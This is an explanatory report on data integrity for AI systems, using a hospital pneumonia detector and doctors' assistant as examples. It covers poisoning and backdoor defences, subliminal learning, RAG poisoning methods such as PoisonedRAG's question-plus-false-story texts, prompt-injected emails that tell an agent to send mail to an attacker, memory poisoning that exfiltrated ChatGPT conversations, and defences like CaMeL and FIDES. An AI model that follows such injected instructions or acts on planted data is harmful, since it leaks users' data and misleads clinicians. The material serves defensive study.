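Testing the finished model removes the need to search its training data, but the tests have to cover the right situations. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* uses the misinformation study to argue that benchmark scores cannot be the main sign of safety. It recommends testing models with deliberately misleading medical claims and checking their answers against biomedical databases.

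The hospitals would also need test scans whose labels somebody has confirmed separately. If they set aside a random tenth of the pool for testing, some of the technician's false labels would be in the test set, and the model would be marked wrong for recognising those cases of pneumonia. They should also break down the results by type of case, because good overall accuracy can hide total failure on a rare class, as Dahme's mislabelled trucks showed.

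Backdoors are harder to find because a tester who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to type it. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presents models with various planted backdoors so that researchers can measure how well their detection methods work.

A developer who suspects poisoning but can't find it can train the model further on data they trust. The 2025 review found that this worked quite well in several settings. The method requires enough trustworthy data, which the developer has to check.

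### Letting many models vote

*Certified defences* don't try to identify the bad records. They guarantee mathematically that a limited number of them cannot change a particular answer. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, describe the best-known method:

1. A hash of each record assigns it to one of *k* groups. The assignment depends only on the record itself, so adding or removing one record never moves another.
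2. The developer trains a separate model on each group, with a fixed order and random seed so that the same group always produces the same model.
3. To classify a new scan, all *k* models vote, and the most popular answer wins.

An attacker who inserts or deletes one record affects one group and therefore one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from the leading answer to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the votes for the top two answers, the result is safe against

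⌊(*n*₁ − *n*₂) / 2⌋

insertions or deletions, where the brackets mean rounding down. (If a tie would go to the runner-up, the gap counts as one vote smaller.)

Suppose the hospitals train 1,001 models on about 1,048 scans each, and for a new patient 700 vote "pneumonia" and 301 vote "clear". Inserting or deleting up to 199 records cannot change the answer, because 199 switched votes would still leave "pneumonia" ahead by 501 to 500. One more switched vote would reverse the result. The guarantee holds regardless of what the records contain or how well the attacker knows the system. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that it also covers backdoors whose trigger appears in the new scan, provided the trigger would not have made the models misclassify the scan without the poisoned records.

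An altered record counts as two changes, because the attacker in effect deletes the old version and inserts a new one, possibly in a different group. The same vote therefore withstands only 99 altered labels. Levine and Feizi offer a variant for cases where only the labels are in doubt. It assigns scans to groups without using their labels, and each model can be trained on all the images but only its own group's labels. A flipped label then counts as only one change.

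The technician flipped 2,048 labels. Even the variant would need at least 4,096 models, each with 256 labels and all voting the same way, to guarantee an answer against that many flips.

Smaller groups make weaker models, so the guarantee costs accuracy. Levine and Feizi measured this on 60,000 handwritten digits and 50,000 small photographs. The third column gives the number of changes that at least half of the test images could withstand while the vote was still correct:

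| Data and type of attack | Models | Changes withstood | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, records inserted or deleted | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% |
| Digits, records inserted or deleted | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% |
| Photographs, records inserted or deleted | 50 | 9 | 70.2% |
| Photographs, records inserted or deleted | 250 | 5 | 55.7% |
| Photographs, labels flipped | 1,000 | 392 | 89.0% |

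With 250 models instead of 50, answers about the photographs withstood fewer changes, because the individual models became so poor that they rarely agreed. The main computational burden is running every model for each answer. Training is a smaller burden because each model learns from little data. Training all 1,200 models for digits took about six and a half hours on one GPU.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) later strengthened the guarantees somewhat by dividing the data more finely and using each record in several models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task needs at least *n* clean records to learn and the dataset has *N* records, no defence can tolerate many more than *N*/*n* poisoned ones. If a useful pneumonia detector needs 10,000 scans, the hospitals' pool could tolerate only about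 100 poisoned scans. If the conjecture is true, voting is already close to the best possible defence, and further progress has to come from models that learn from fewer examples.

Language models are harder to certify because each word a model writes affects all the words after it, and a harmless answer can take many forms. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) therefore certifies two properties. *Stability* means that poisoning cannot change any token of the answer, and *validity* means that it cannot make the model produce a particular harmful phrase. For the doctors' assistant, validity is often more useful, because doctors don't care if the wording changes as long as the assistant never recommends a fatal dose. However, certifying validity requires someone to list the harmful phrases in advance.

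Ghitu and Wicker apply this to the later stages of training. They certified the validity of an AI agent's commands to other software against an attacker who could modify up to 0.5% of the dataset. In tests with actual backdoors, voting cut the attackers' success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. Every model in the group has to run to produce an answer, and they call the time this takes an open problem. Fine-tuning only part of each model reduces the delay but weakens the guarantee.

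### Poison that passes inspection

All the filters above look for something visibly wrong with a record. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that records can influence a model without any visible sign, an effect they called *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the experiment. A "teacher" model told to be obsessed with cats continues sequences of numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on those numbers then sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal, although the numbers never mention cats. The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different model families, which made it less useful to an attacker.

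Draganov and colleagues removed that limit. They told a teacher model to love a certain target, such as the United Kingdom or Catholicism, and to answer 52,000 everyday prompts concisely. They then deleted every answer that matched one of about 100 telltale patterns or in which a language model, told about the attack, detected any positive feeling towards the target. The remaining data looked like a dataset of short answers. For example, the teacher answered a prompt to explain what an API is with "A software intermediary."

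Models from other families still picked up the preference. The paper then tests six defences, and five more on some of the attacks. No filter in the main tests caught more than 6% of the poisoned records. Without inside knowledge of the attack, the judge caught between 0.1% and 1.2%, less than the 7.8% it had flagged in clean data. With a full description of the attack, it caught at most 5.8%. The pro-British answers it removed included a list of things people forget for a party, one of which was "bin liners".

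Rewriting helped more, but not enough. When a second model paraphrased every answer, the share of cases in which GPT-4.1 named Catholicism as its favourite fell from 64% to 44%, and the share in which GPT-4.1 mini named Ronald Reagan fell from 78% to 24%. Draganov and colleagues call such reductions marginal. That understates the second one, but both rates remained high compared with those of a model trained on clean data, which hardly ever gave these answers.

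Graf and colleagues also tested rewriting on poisoned web text. Rewriting removed gibberish and odd repeated instructions but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims about companies. This is expected, because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning of the text, including any false claims. It is harder to explain why a preference would survive paraphrasing when the text doesn't express it. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models share associations between the target and subtle habits of wording, but they haven't identified which habits.

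Testing the finished models worked in simple cases. Direct questions about preferences raised suspicion of a poisoned model in every evaluation, compared with 30% for a clean model. Testing worked much less well when the preference appeared only after a trigger, as with one backdoor that made the model favour Catholicism after a mention of Reagan.

The attack has practical limits. In the main tests, the attacker wrote every answer in the dataset. When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean answers, success depended on the percentage poisoned, so 2,000 poisoned records out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. An attacker with 250 documents in a web-sized dataset would probably achieve nothing this way. The researchers didn't test whether human reviewers would notice anything. The more likely victim is a developer who fine-tunes on answers generated by somebody else's model. With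 a reliable record of which model that was, the developer would know whom they are trusting. Voting would not help, because every group of records would contain poison.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the original effect to LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. If so, developers could avoid the effect by training all the weights. But Cloud's team had found it most reliably in OpenAI's models, and the paper's experiments use open models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. *Defense via Consensus* (2026) proposes training the student on the outputs of several teachers instead of one. That makes sense if only one teacher has the hidden preference, but would fail if the same attacker had influenced them all.

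### Honest mistakes and outdated records

A bribed technician, a tired radiologist and an old guideline can all lead the doctors' assistant to the same wrong answer. The data rarely shows which of them was responsible, but the remedies differ. A larger dataset helps with random mistakes, which partly cancel out, but not with a rule that everyone misunderstood, such as how to label a faint shadow, because every new batch repeats the error. The hospitals would have to correct the instructions and relabel the affected scans. An attacker adapts to the checks, so the hospitals should choose scans for a second reading at random and not tell the people who supplied the labels which ones they chose.

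Records that were correct when they were made can become outdated. A set of chest X-rays that ends in 2018 contains no cases of COVID-19 pneumonia, however careful its radiologists were. Engineers call changes between the training data and the data a model later receives *data drift*. Drift can make a model unreliable even if the disease itself stays the same. Suppose the hospitals' model detects 90% of pneumonia cases and wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients. Among 1,000 patients like those in the training data, 300 have pneumonia. The model flags 270 of them and 70 healthy people, so 79% of its alarms are correct. If a clinic then uses it for routine screening, where only 50 in 1,000 patients have pneumonia, it flags 45 of them and 95 healthy people, so only 32% of its alarms are correct.

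The hospitals can detect drift by recording the date of every scan and comparing recent scans with the training data, for example by type of machine or patients' ages. A better test is the model's accuracy on recent cases with a confirmed diagnosis, but confirmation may take weeks. If accuracy falls, they can retrain on newer scans, but colleagues have had the least time to check those. A hospital that retrains every night could therefore let another bribed technician corrupt the model quickly.

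## What protects the data that a deployed model reads?

The hospitals could attest the doctors' assistant on Monday and get different answers from it on Friday, even though nobody has changed the program or the weights. With each request, the assistant reads guidelines, search results, replies from other software such as the booking system, and notes it stored during earlier conversations. Much of this data didn't exist when the hospitals approved the assistant, so the measurement doesn't cover it. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a model's training data stays fixed after training, whereas operators often continuously update the documents it reads.

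### How retrieval works

Most such assistants use *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), which lets a model answer from documents that were not in its training data. It has five steps:

1. Software splits each guideline into short passages.
2. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. The software stores the vectors in a searchable index.
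4. When a doctor asks a question, the embedding model turns that into a vector too, and the software picks the *k* passages whose vectors are most similar.
5. The software adds those passages to the prompt, and the language model writes an answer.

A common measure of similarity multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. If the question's vector is *q* and the passage's is *t*, the score is

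*q*₁*t*₁ + *q*₂*t*₂ + … + *q*ₙ*t*ₙ.

Errors and tampering can occur at every step. Somebody can edit a guideline before the software splits it, and the split can separate a dose from the warning that follows it. An intruder who alters only a vector can hide a passage from every search without changing the guideline's hash. The index also depends on the version of the embedding model. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, no tool enforces that link, so an operator can update one without the other and get meaningless scores. Whoever controls the search software can also drop or replace passages before they reach the prompt.

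Most of these changes require access to the hospitals' systems. An outsider can usually only add a document, for instance by editing Wikipedia or publishing a web page, but that may be enough.

### PoisonedRAG

Zou, Geng and colleagues gave the first demonstration in *PoisonedRAG* (2024). Their attacker picks a question, such as who runs OpenAI, and a false answer, such as "Tim Cook". The attacker can't see the document collection or query the language model, and in the harder version of the test can't access the retriever either.

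A planted text must be found by the search, and it must lead the model to give the attacker's false answer. Zou and colleagues therefore build it from two parts. The first part, meant for the search, is a copy of the question, since no other text resembles the question more closely. The second is a false story of about 30 words, which they have GPT-4 write and rewrite until a model that reads only the story gives the false answer.

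The researchers planted five texts per question in a collection of 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. The system, which used Google's PaLM 2 model, gave the attacker's answer to 97 of 100 questions. When the planted texts contained only the question, the search always found them, but the attack worked just 3% of the time. It worked 69% of the time when they contained only the false story.

The system retrieved five passages per question, and on average 4.8 of them were the attacker's. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that the attack works only when planted texts outnumber correct ones among the retrieved passages. *Confundo* (2026) argues that existing attacks work only on documents too short for the software to split. Both papers present attacks meant to overcome these limits.

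### Attacks with fewer or subtler documents

In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) plant one document per question. Each document presents the correct answer as formerly accepted, describes invented events that overturned it, and lists authorities that supposedly endorse the false answer. In their example, the document cites newly catalogued studio contracts to "correct" the record of who played Mr Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*. A false medical guideline could take the same form and would be hard to recognise, because genuine updates also describe the old advice as out of date.

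The attack succeeded for 61% to 91% of questions, depending on the dataset and model. These figures probably overstate the danger to a large system. For two of the three datasets, the collection contained at most 200 genuine passages, so the planted document had little competition. The lowest success rates came from the dataset with the most genuine passages, about 9,000. The models were also small, with at most eight billion parameters. Lu and colleagues did not test any defences.

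A filter that checks one document at a time can miss an attack that spans several. In *InceptionRAG*, Zhang (2026) spreads a false claim over several documents so that the model must combine them to reach the wrong conclusion. Zhang reports success rates above 80% and finds that models with stronger reasoning are more vulnerable, presumably because they are better at drawing the inference the attacker intends. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) lists other variants that use invisible characters or poisoned images, or that aim to stop the system from answering.

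### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected case outside the laboratory is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. Few people read the sites. In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, suggested that they might instead be intended for AI models, a practice it called "LLM grooming".

A month later NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It asked about each claim in three ways, which gave 450 responses. About a third repeated the false claim, and 56 linked to the network's articles. However, only one of the three prompts was a neutral question. The second assumed that the claim was true, and the third was a request for help spreading it.

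Maxim Alyukov and colleagues found much lower rates in an August 2025 study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. Across four chatbots, 5% of responses repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites. The researchers attribute these responses mainly to *data voids*, subjects that reliable outlets have published little about, so a search finds whatever exists. They therefore see little evidence that anyone has successfully manipulated the models.

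Both studies show that chatbots sometimes repeat the network's claims, but neither shows that its operators intended this. The explanation matters for defence, because filtering training data would not help if the chatbot finds the article through a live search. Data voids can also occur in medicine. If only three web pages discuss a new drug's side effects, someone who adds four more can control most of what the assistant reads about those effects.

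### Prompt injection is an integrity failure

False text can give a model wrong beliefs, and prompt injection can also make it act on an attacker's instructions. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an AI agent (a model that can operate other software) to summarise recent emails and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails tells the agent to ignore its instructions and send the top email in the mailbox to an attacker.

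The language model receives the operator's instructions, the user's request and the email as one sequence of text. Labels mark the source of each part, and developers train models to respect them, but nothing forces a model to do so. If the model follows instructions in the email, a stranger's text gains the authority of the user's request. Biba's strict policy forbids this flow from a low-integrity source to a high-integrity decision. It can happen without anyone altering stored data.

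A signature on the data doesn't stop someone from putting instructions in it. Suppose the hospital's record system signs every admission form, and a patient writes in the "other symptoms" box that the assistant should email the ward's patient list to a certain address. The signature is valid, and the form did come from that patient. Mail servers can authenticate the domain that sent an email, but Costa and colleagues still treat the body of every email as untrusted. To be safe, a system has to distinguish sources that may supply facts from people who may give it instructions.

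Newer models resist the standard attacks better. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested each model, without special protection, on 949 tasks that included an attack. The attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and never against GPT-5.5. They warn that this does not show immunity, because the benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks. In a large public competition where attackers could adapt, some attacks succeeded against every leading model.

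### Poisoned memory

An agent that keeps notes can carry an injected instruction from one conversation into the next. In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a web page could make ChatGPT store an instruction in its long-term memory. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to Rehberger's server. OpenAI blocked the route the app used to send out the data.

The same year, Zhaorun Chen and colleagues planted records in the memories and document collections of several agents. With less than 0.1% of the records poisoned, the attack succeeded at least 80% of the time on average when a request contained their trigger. The agents behaved almost normally otherwise.

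Signing an assistant's saved notes could make false information in them look more trustworthy. Suppose the assistant reads a false dose on a web page, saves it as a note and signs the note. A month later, the signature correctly shows that the assistant wrote the note, but the false dose looks like the assistant's own conclusion. The note therefore needs a label identifying its source as an untrusted web page, and anything the assistant derives from the note should carry the same label.

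### Signed and versioned document stores

The hospitals can at least control their own collection of guidelines. They could accept only documents signed by the medical society or a named member of staff, and store each passage with its document's hash and version number. A Merkle tree over both the passages and their vectors would reveal tampering even if an intruder altered only the index. The retrieval program could run in a TEE and include the tree's root and a hash of the embedding model in its attestation.

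For every answer, the program would then log the question, the index version, and the hashes of the passages it used. If an answer gave a doctor the wrong dose for a drug, the hospitals could find the passage the error came from, see who had signed it, and warn everyone who had received an answer based on it. Like any signed dataset, the index would need protection against rollback.

This would stop an outsider from planting texts, as in PoisonedRAG, but it would not stop an employee who has permission to sign. It also helps little on the open web, where few pages are signed and a proof of origin identifies only the domain. The log records what the model received, but not whether the text was true or how the model used it.

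### Combining answers from separate passages

When a model reads ten passages together, a statement in one of them that the earlier advice has been withdrawn can lead the model to disregard the other nine. *RobustRAG*, a design from *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024), prevents this by having the model answer the question separately for each passage or small group of passages. Software then combines the answers. In one version, it extracts keywords from every answer and keeps the frequent ones, and the model writes a final answer from those. Another version combines the model's predictions for each next word across the passages or groups.

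If nine passages give a dose of 500 milligrams and a planted one gives 5,000, the planted passage affects only one of the ten answers, and the software discards its figure. This defense allows a mathematical guarantee as long as the attacker controls few enough passages, as do the voting models that defend against poisoned training data. The defense fails if six of the ten passages are planted, and in PoisonedRAG nearly all the retrieved passages were.

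Separation also causes problems when the minority of passages is right. If the medical society issued a new dose yesterday and nine older passages give the old one, the software will discard the new guideline just as it would discard ToxicRAG's forgery. The hospitals would have to remove outdated guidelines from the collection first. Separation makes it harder to answer questions that require combining passages, such as a dose from one and an adjustment for kidney disease from another. But it makes sense against Zhang's attack, which depends on the model combining documents, and Zhang proposes a defence of this kind.

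Later designs use more information about the passages. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) looks for a large set of passages that don't contradict one another, giving priority to those the search engine ranked highest. Because it relies on that ranking, it generally works worse when the poisoned passage is ranked first than when it is ranked tenth. *PRA-RAG* (2026) calculates an upper limit on how far poisoned passages can shift the combined meaning. It is designed mainly for false texts, not for prompt injection.

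*Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025) instead tries to remove planted passages before the model reads them, partly by looking for suspicious similarities in wording. With ten planted passages for every genuine one, it cut the attack's success rate from 99% to 18%. Attackers who knew about the defence succeeded 12% of the time when they replaced words with synonyms and 8% when they paraphrased.

Success rates like these can mislead because they omit the errors a defence adds. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) compared answers to the same questions with and without several defences. Some defended systems gave the attacker's answer where the undefended system had not. Adding cautionary instructions to the prompt could make the model agree with the attacker more often, and detectors based on search scores could fail when planted passages dominated. The tests used adapted versions of the defences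 and 100 questions per PoisonedRAG test, so they don't establish how well the originals perform. A hospital should measure how often a defence turns a correct answer into a wrong one before adopting it.

### CaMeL: plan first, read later

None of these methods reliably stops a model from obeying instructions hidden in a document. *Information-flow control* instead assumes that the model will sometimes obey them, and limits what can happen as a result.

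Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues presented the leading example, CaMeL, in 2025. It uses two language models, an idea that the programmer Simon Willison had proposed two years earlier. A *privileged* model plans the work without ever seeing untrusted text, and a *quarantined* model with no tools reads that text.

Suppose a doctor asks, "Read my three newest emails. If one of them asks for a meeting, put it in my calendar." One of the emails contains an instruction to forward the mailbox to an attacker. CaMeL would handle the request as follows:

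1. The privileged model sees only the doctor's request and descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program that fetches the emails, asks whether any of them requests a meeting and, if so, extracts the details and creates the event.
2. A separate piece of software, the interpreter, runs the program. It stores the emails in a variable that the privileged model can't see.
3. The quarantined model reads the emails and returns "yes" or "no". If the answer is yes, it also returns the date, time and participants.
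4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. Before it creates the event, it checks these tags against the hospital's policy, for example that nobody receives an invitation containing text they may not read.

The malicious email might trick the quarantined model into inventing a meeting, but it can't get the mailbox forwarded, because the program has no forwarding step. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the tags are still necessary because separating the two models protects only the choice of actions. An attacker can still tamper with the data that a permitted action uses, such as the address on an email that the doctor asked the agent to send.

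According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents on simulated office work, travel booking, banking and workplace chat. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran AgentDojo's banking tasks with newer models. With the policy checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but it completed only 18 of 48 ordinary runs, about half as many as without the checks.

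A few attacks succeeded with the checks off. In one case, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program that could carry out any command in the file, which gave the file's author control of every tool.

### FIDES: decide step by step

Microsoft's FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, doesn't need a complete plan in advance. It labels all data as trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from both is untrusted. It also records who may read each item. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one email, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read text derived from both.

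For the doctor's request, the planning model first calls the email tool. FIDES stores the untrusted emails in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name, so the conversation remains trusted. The planning model then uses a quarantined model to check whether the emails contain a meeting request, and restricts the reply to "yes" or "no". The planning model can read this reply because one bit cannot hold an instruction. If the reply is "yes", it has the quarantined model put the meeting details in a second variable, then passes that variable to the calendar tool without reading its contents.

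Strictly speaking, untrusted data has influenced an action. A policy that allows only trusted data to trigger actions would stop the agent from creating the event. Costa and colleagues suggest a looser policy that accepts yes-or-no answers. They did not include these answers in their benchmark tests because most of the tasks don't need them.

In those tests, an ordinary agent using GPT-4o fell for 152 attacks, once the researchers had removed the cases that AgentDojo had misjudged. FIDES fell for 21 without policy checks and for none with them. The checks also stopped every attack on the ordinary agent, so what FIDES adds is mainly the ability to get more work done under them. These are the percentages of tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking:

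| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Workplace chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

FIDES did badly on travel because GPT-4o often misused the variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of those tasks. The losses in banking are harder to avoid because the data is meant to determine the action in many of the tasks, which require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, such as paying a bill.

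Garby and colleagues deal with such tasks by letting the agent's program mark a particular piece of data as trusted. Their agent completed roughly twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its checks on, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the attacker had replaced a bill with a false one, which the agent paid. A signature could help here if the agent trusted only bills signed by a known supplier.

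### What gets past the labels

The guarantees depend on tracking every flow, and CaMeL misses some. It tags a variable when the program changes it, but an unchanged variable can also leak information. Suppose a program sets "rich" to yes, then changes it to no if a secret bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the variable stays untagged, and the program can email its value to anyone. Garby and colleagues found a flaw of this kind and built a system whose tracking they proved correct by computer. Their proof assumes that the sources are labelled correctly. FIDES is designed to ignore leaks of this kind, because blocking them all would rule out too many useful tasks.

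Labels can also disappear when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL but with no policies configured, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. An entry in the applicant database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents treated the entry as data. But the coordinating agent pasted the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole message as instructions from its user and sent the email.

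Their remedy is to send instructions and data through separate channels, so that the third agent's planning model never sees the data. On their benchmark, averaged over five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, in 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and in none with the separate channels. In another test, on industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL on each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Separate channels lowered the rate by another 3.2 points on average. Most failures occurred because the agent had committed to a plan before seeing the data and couldn't add a step it later needed.

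Neither CaMeL nor FIDES checks whether a document is true. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an email could still make the quarantined model produce an empty summary, and their policies normally treat a reply to the user as harmless. If a planted guideline gives ten times the right dose and a doctor asks the assistant for the dose, the assistant gives the wrong dose without calling a dangerous tool or breaking a rule, and the doctor prescribes it.

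## What do official guidance and law require?

Official guidance recommends some of the hospitals' data checks, and European Union law will require some of them. The main American guidance is voluntary. The EU's AI Act is binding, but its rules on the quality of training data cover only systems it classes as high-risk and do not apply yet.

### The joint sheet of May 2025

The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote the American guidance, *AI Data Security* (2025), with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is for organisations that use AI in their daily work, such as government agencies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA only encourages these organisations to review it, in *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025).

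The sheet uses the US intelligence agencies' definition of data integrity. In general, data integrity is how far people can trust data because of its history and because it follows the organisation's rules. For data in transit, it is how far the data can be shown not to have changed unexpectedly. Hospital B's export could meet both parts of the definition, because it came from the hospital, every label was a permitted word, and nothing changed on the way to the cloud.

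The sheet recommends ten practices, which mostly concern secrecy or tampering:

| Practice | Main concern |
|---|---|
| 1. Use reliable sources and track provenance | Origin |
| 2. Check hashes in storage and transport | Tampering |
| 3. Sign the data and every revision | Tampering and origin |
| 4. Use trusted computing infrastructure | Secrecy and tampering during processing |
| 5. Classify data and control access | Secrecy |
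| 6. Encrypt data | Secrecy |
| 7. Use certified storage devices | Secrecy |
| 8. Use privacy-preserving techniques | Secrecy |
| 9. Delete data securely | Secrecy |
| 10. Keep reassessing the risks | All of these |

None of the ten is mainly about correctness. The first is to use accurate data, preferably from authoritative sources, but it includes no method for checking whether the data is accurate. The third is for whoever revises data to sign the revision, which would have helped against the technician at hospital B.

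The fourth practice recommends "secure enclaves", another name for TEEs, to keep information protected and unaltered during computation, which is in-use integrity. The sheet goes too far when it also claims that trusted infrastructure reduces the risks from "unverified or altered data" and calls it essential where the accuracy of data directly affects decisions. An enclave without a program that checks the data would process the false labels like any others.

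### Supply chain, modified data and drift

The rest of the sheet deals with three areas of risk, and most of its advice on correctness is here.

The first area is the *data supply chain*. Drawing heavily on work by Carlini and colleagues, the sheet advises dataset compilers to publish a hash for every file and downloaders to discard files that don't match. A raw web crawl has no compiler and no original hashes, so the sheet recommends looking for consensus. For example, a developer might trust an image and its caption only if they appear together on many websites. The Pravda network shows how somebody could fake such a consensus. The sheet advises organisations that lack the resources to check web-crawled data not to use it for now.

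The sheet also advises buyers to "strongly consider" requiring suppliers to certify that their datasets and models are free from *known* compromised data. It calls this "attesting", meaning a formal statement rather than a hardware report. A supplier who had never looked for poisoned data could honestly sign one. The sheet sets a stricter standard for those who compile datasets, who should be able to certify, to the best of their ability, that a dataset contained no malicious or inaccurate material when they published it. But it says nobody can yet prescribe precise methods for filtering out such material at web scale.

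The second area, *maliciously modified data*, also includes honest errors, missing descriptions, unrepresentative samples and accidental duplicates. The sheet recommends searching for outliers, removing duplicates, comparing facts with other sources, and combining the outputs of several models by vote. It suggests cleaning the data again before every round of training.

The sheet suggests adding clean examples until they outnumber the poisoned ones and the model "forgets" the poison. Five months later, fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues showed that extra clean examples do little to stop a backdoor, though they may still help against other kinds of poisoning.

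The third area is *data drift*. The sheet recommends monitoring a model's inputs and outputs and retraining it on current data. As a rule of thumb, it suggests that slow changes are probably drift, while sudden ones are more likely to be an attack. But one of its examples of drift, a data source that switches from miles to kilometres, would change the numbers suddenly. An attacker can also avoid sudden changes, for instance by planting a backdoor or mislabelling only a rare class.

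The sheet's title refers to data used to "operate" AI systems, but the sheet does not cover prompt injection or the documents a deployed model retrieves. The hospitals would need other guidance for the doctors' assistant.

### The NIST and ETSI documents behind the sheet

For technical details, NSA and its partners refer mostly to NIST, the US standards institute. The more specific references are:

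- for signatures, FIPS 204 and FIPS 205, two standards from 2024 designed to withstand quantum computers;
- for storage, FIPS 140-3, which sets security requirements for the hardware and software that encrypt data;
- for encrypted connections, Special Publication 800-52;
- for erasing drives, Special Publication 800-88.

FIPS stands for Federal Information Processing Standards. They bind US federal agencies, but a private hospital can choose whether to follow them.

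NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and NIST's catalogue of attacks on machine learning are broader. An organisation would use them to decide which risks to worry about, not to test a particular dataset. The sheet cites a 2021 report on data supply chain security from ETSI, a European standards body, to support tracking where data came from and checking it regularly.

The precise requirements therefore concern keys, encryption and storage. An auditor can look up whether a storage device has a FIPS 140-3 certificate. The sheet gives no comparable criterion for the content of a dataset, such as a maximum rate of wrong labels.

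### Article 10 of the AI Act: data quality

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on providers of *high-risk* systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, education or credit scoring. Others are high-risk because they are regulated products, or safety components of such products, that need an outside assessment. Many medical devices need such an assessment, so the pneumonia detector would probably be high-risk if the hospitals marketed it in the EU.

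The current text of the act is in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy. Article 10 covers the data that providers use to train, validate and test a model. It requires suitable practices for, among other things:

- how they collected the data and where it came from;
- how they labelled, cleaned and updated it;
- what they assume the data measures;
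- biases that could affect people's health, safety or rights;
- gaps in the data and how to fill them.

Article 10 also sets a standard for the data itself. Datasets must be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the system's intended purpose. The article therefore requires correctness, which none of the sheet's ten practices provides. Because of the qualifier "to the best extent possible", one wrong label would not break the law, but a provider that had never looked for wrong labels could hardly claim to have done its best.

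Providers must also consider the setting in which people will use the system. A provider that sold the pneumonia detector for routine screening would have to account for how much rarer pneumonia is in that setting, even if every label were correct.

Article 10 does not mention hashes, signatures or TEEs. A provider could document the origin of its data with contracts and collection records, and the article does not require evidence that nobody has since altered the files.

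Providers may use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health records, to look for bias only if other data would not suffice. They must protect it with state-of-the-art security, keep other parties from accessing it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The 2026 amendments moved these rules from Article 10 to a new Article 4a. A TEE could help keep a cloud provider from accessing the data, but Article 4a also forbids transferring it to other parties. The article does not specify whether sending encrypted records to a rented TEE counts as a transfer.

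### Article 15: resistance to poisoning

Article 15 requires the finished system to have suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. Providers must state its accuracy in the instructions for use. If the system keeps learning after release, they must also reduce the risk that its biased outputs become its next training data.

The article names data poisoning. Where appropriate, providers need measures "to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks that manipulate the training data. The same applies to attacks on pre-trained components, such as a model that somebody else released and the provider fine-tunes, and to inputs designed to make a model err. Those inputs could arguably include prompt injection, although the article does not use that term.

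The article's general rule requires systems to resist "unauthorised third parties". The technician at hospital B was an authorised insider, so a provider might argue that the rule does not apply to bribed staff. But the sentence on data poisoning has no such limit, and the false labels would count as errors under Article 10 whoever made them.

The 2026 amendments also made explicit that authorities will treat a high-risk system as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it meets the relevant conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. This rule does not cover accuracy, robustness or Article 10. The hospitals could not use it for a medical device because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices.

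### When the duties apply

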